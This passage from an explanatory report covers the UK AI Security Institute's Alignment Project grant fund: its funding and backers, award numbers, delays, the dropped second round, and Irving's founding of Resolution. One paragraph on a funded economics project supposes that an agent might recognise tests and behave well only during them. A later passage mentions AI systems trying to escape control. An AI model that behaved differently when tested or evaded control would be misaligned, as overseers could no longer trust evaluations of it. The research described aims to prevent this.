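The Alignment Project had three times the money of the institute's previous grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, and a maximum grant five times as high. The institute had opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025 for research on AI security. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes it as a £5 million programme, and UK AISI's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The institute's first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supported 20 projects on how AI might disrupt society and critical infrastructure.

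The £15 million was also large relative to the institute's own budget, equal to nearly a quarter of the £66 million that DSIT (2025) allocated to the institute for 2025/26. However, partners paid an unknown part of the £15 million. The sum was only about 0.1 per cent of DSIT's £13.9 billion research budget.

The fund was larger than Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight. Schmidt Sciences, which had started its own AI safety programme in February 2025, had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects by July, about half the value of the new fund. Some people who follow AI safety still thought £15 million unimpressive, and presumed that Open Philanthropy spent more than that each year on AI safety as a whole. Transformer wrote that the sum "pales in comparison" to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

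Both views are reasonable. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, £15 million pays for 150 researchers for one year. That could make a real difference to a neglected specialism. But the alignment team thought its problems could occupy a tenfold increase in theorists, and £15 million would not sustain that many.

The government invited more partners to join from the start, and the institute's later budgets help explain why it needed them. DSIT has since planned £60 million a year for the institute from 2026/27 to 2029/30, slightly less than in the launch year. Any extra money for the fund would have to come from outside funders or from the institute's own research and testing.

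## How far the launch's promises were kept

### New researchers

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and in February 2026 announced grants for 60, roughly 7.5 per cent of all applicants.

The winners came from far fewer places. The 60 projects come from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But they cover a wide range of fields, including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

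One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who work on mechanism and information design. This field looks for rules, incentives and ways of sharing information that lead people to a good result even when each pursues their own interests. In an auction, the standard example, the seller does not know the most each bidder would pay, and bidders have a reason to understate it. But if bids are sealed and the winner pays only the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding the most they would pay. People who supervise an advanced AI system face a similar problem, because the system may know things they do not and may have different aims.

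Part of the project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. Another part, "memory design", relies on engineers being able to choose what an AI system remembers and make it forget the rest, which they can't do with people. Suppose a company tests an agent a thousand times before letting it handle real accounts. An agent that remembered the tests might learn to recognise them and behave well only during tests. Wiping its memory would make this harder, but the agent would also forget what its customers had told it. The economists want a systematic way to weigh such losses in capability against gains in safety.

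It is unclear how typical Bergemann and Morris are, because UK AISI did not say how many applicants or winners had worked on alignment before.

At least one prominent grant winner, LawZero, was not a newcomer. The non-profit, founded by Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for "Scientist AI", a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language that people can follow. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. The board had no published role in choosing grants, but the UK government described it in February as leading the project. When UK AISI announced the grant, it should have explained how it handled this conflict of interest.

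### The funding gap

The original £15 million did not cover the proposals the institute liked. On 27 November 2025, Irving (2025) appealed for donors on Bluesky. He wrote that his team had found about 100 very promising proposals, which left a funding gap of £13 million to £17 million.

By February the coalition had raised another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. UK AISI welcomed six new backers:

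- OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million;
- Microsoft;
- Australia's AI Safety Institute;
- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund;
- Sympatico Ventures;
- Renaissance Philanthropy.

With Australia, the coalition included public bodies from three countries instead of two. This is still weak evidence for the "global consensus" ministers cited at the launch.

The £27 million was spread over 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. At that average, the £15 million announced at launch would have paid for about 33 projects, so the new money nearly doubled the number. Irving probably never expected to fund all 100 proposals, because the £15 million plus the gap he described totalled £28 million to £32 million, enough for 62 to 71 projects of average size. About 40 shortlisted teams got nothing, though some may have been rejected on merit.

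Researchers probably received less cash than the average suggests. If AWS's credits of up to £5 million are part of the £27 million, the rest comes to about £367,000 per project, and less if other backers also gave computing power or if investors' money counts towards the total. Credits may be as useful as cash to a team that trains models, but a theorist cannot use them to hire a postdoctoral researcher.

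OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the total, so the researchers are partly funded by a company whose methods they may need to criticise. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said in the UK government press release that no organisation could solve the hardest problems alone and that the field needed independent teams "testing different assumptions and approaches". Irving (2026) similarly argues in *Reflections on AISI* that safety teams inside AI companies tend to choose from a narrow range of strategies. Money from a company can help to widen that range if the company does not choose the projects. The fund's rules left some doubt about whether it would, since each backer could score proposals by its own criteria.

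### The delay

UK AISI planned to give applicants decisions by 19 November 2025. Irving's appeal came eight days after that date, and the government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, three months late and 29 weeks after the launch.

It is unclear when individual applicants learned they had been funded. Some may have known before the public did, but the institute could hardly have promised money to all 60 teams while it was still looking for up to £17 million. A team that learned of its grant in February could not realistically have started much before March, the start date the institute had offered as a concession.

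The delay was probably worthwhile if the search for donors caused it. If the institute had kept to its timetable with only the launch money, it could have funded little more than half as many projects. It could also have moved faster by funding the best 30 projects in November and adding others as donors joined.

### Venture capital

No company is publicly known to have received any of the venture capital offered at the launch. By February 2026, the UK government described the project's support as grants, computing power and mentoring from UK AISI's scientists. It did not mention venture capital, and UK AISI called all 60 winners "grant awardees".

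The offer was still on the fund's website in August. Investors do not always announce their deals, so a start-up may have received money quietly. But much of the research the institute wanted was a poor fit for venture capital from the start. An investor needs something to sell, and a theorem about debate is most useful when everyone can read it for free. Tools that monitor AI agents would have been a more likely investment.

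### The second round

When the fund opened, the AI Security Institute headed its timetable "Key dates for Round 1", which implied that there would be more rounds. In February 2026 the institute and the government both said that applications for the next round would open that summer, and in March the institute still expected this. But by August the institute had written on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, "We are unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it said it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

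It gave no reason, but two are plausible. According to the same website, the first round had awarded the whole fund, over £27 million, so a second would have needed new donors. The institute was also losing people who had run the first round. Other academic grants could replace part of what the fund did, though perhaps without the outside backers or the funding for non-profits and companies.

The government found more money for AI that autumn. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million, eight times the fund's launch sum, for testing, research and technical standards. The institute could spend some of this on alignment, which would ease the pressure on its planned budget of £60 million a year, but the Treasury did not commit it to doing so. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security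 Programs* (2026) itemises £621 million of the plan's allocations, including £165 million for biosecurity and £15 million for an AI challenge prize, but none specifically for alignment research.

Ministers were still interested in the underlying risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published twelve days before the Treasury's plan, explicitly mentions loss of control, which DSIT's press release on the institute's renaming had not done. The government would consider strengthening a cyber security bill to protect hospitals and utilities against loss of control, and was working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. It also promised support for AI verification, the checking of companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems. These measures would help the country notice a dangerous system or limit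 the damage, but would do little to help anyone build a system that does not try to escape control.

The AI Security Institute has kept an alignment team. In October 2026 it advertised one job on the team, to lead work on the risks of AI agents and ways to reduce them.

### Irving's departure and Resolution

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced that he was leaving the institute for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, though he would continue to advise the institute. He told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, in an interview that the move was better for his partner.

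He then co-founded Resolution, a non-profit research organisation based in Berkeley. According to its launch announcement, the founders include two other members of the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. Four more founders came from Timaeus, a research group that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. More researchers from the alignment team were joining.

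Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy. The base sum is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The Alignment Project launched with roughly $20 million, so the base sum alone is more than five times as large and the full grant about eight times. The full grant also nearly equals the government's extra funding for the whole institute, which *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, converts to $161 million.

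Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant, compared with the fund's 29 weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because Coefficient Giving had one proposal to judge and the institute had over 800. Still, it shows how much faster a single donor can move than a government-led coalition with an open competition.

Resolution continues much of the alignment team's research, including work on debate and asymptotic guarantees, but relies less on bringing in new people. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the team at the institute had bet on "field building", whereas Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines". It will still hire, and hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, but it will also spend heavily on AI systems that do part of the research. Irving thinks theory suits this approach because proofs can be checked, so researchers can train and use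 AI systems on theoretical problems more reliably than on tasks where success is a matter of judgement.

This could weaken the case for another round of the fund, because AI might now do some of the work that the alignment team had wanted more theorists to do. However, Resolution is not confident that automation will succeed in time, partly because AI systems make mistakes and some errors of research judgement are very hard to catch. It also does not plan to hire people early in their careers who need a lot of mentoring, and admits that it may reduce their opportunities by competing for the experienced researchers who could start other organisations. A second round could have helped with this problem. Resolution will pass on a small part of its grant to outside researchers, but has not said how much.

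Irving called his job at the institute his favourite so far and wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that it had done "a tremendous amount to sharpen the conversation around AI risks" inside and outside government. He told 80,000 Hours that governments sometimes listen only to other governments, so the institute could get foreign governments to consider research by independent groups as well as its own. His main criticism was that the institute found it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers. He is not a neutral judge, since he still advises the institute and encourages people to work there.

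He had also changed his mind about where safety research should be done, a question central to the fund. When he left Google DeepMind for the institute, he believed most of the technical safety research he would want to do should be done inside AI companies, which have better access to the strongest models. "This was a bad take!" he wrote in *Reflections on AISI*. He now thinks independent researchers may find the strategies that work.

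But he does not think research funding is enough. When 80,000 Hours asked him when AI development should slow down, he answered "Now", and added that the best moment had probably already passed. One of his reasons is that methods that make AI safe may turn out to be more expensive than those that do not, and perhaps two to ten times slower. Companies racing each other would then have a strong reason not to use them, even if researchers supported by the fund had published them for free.
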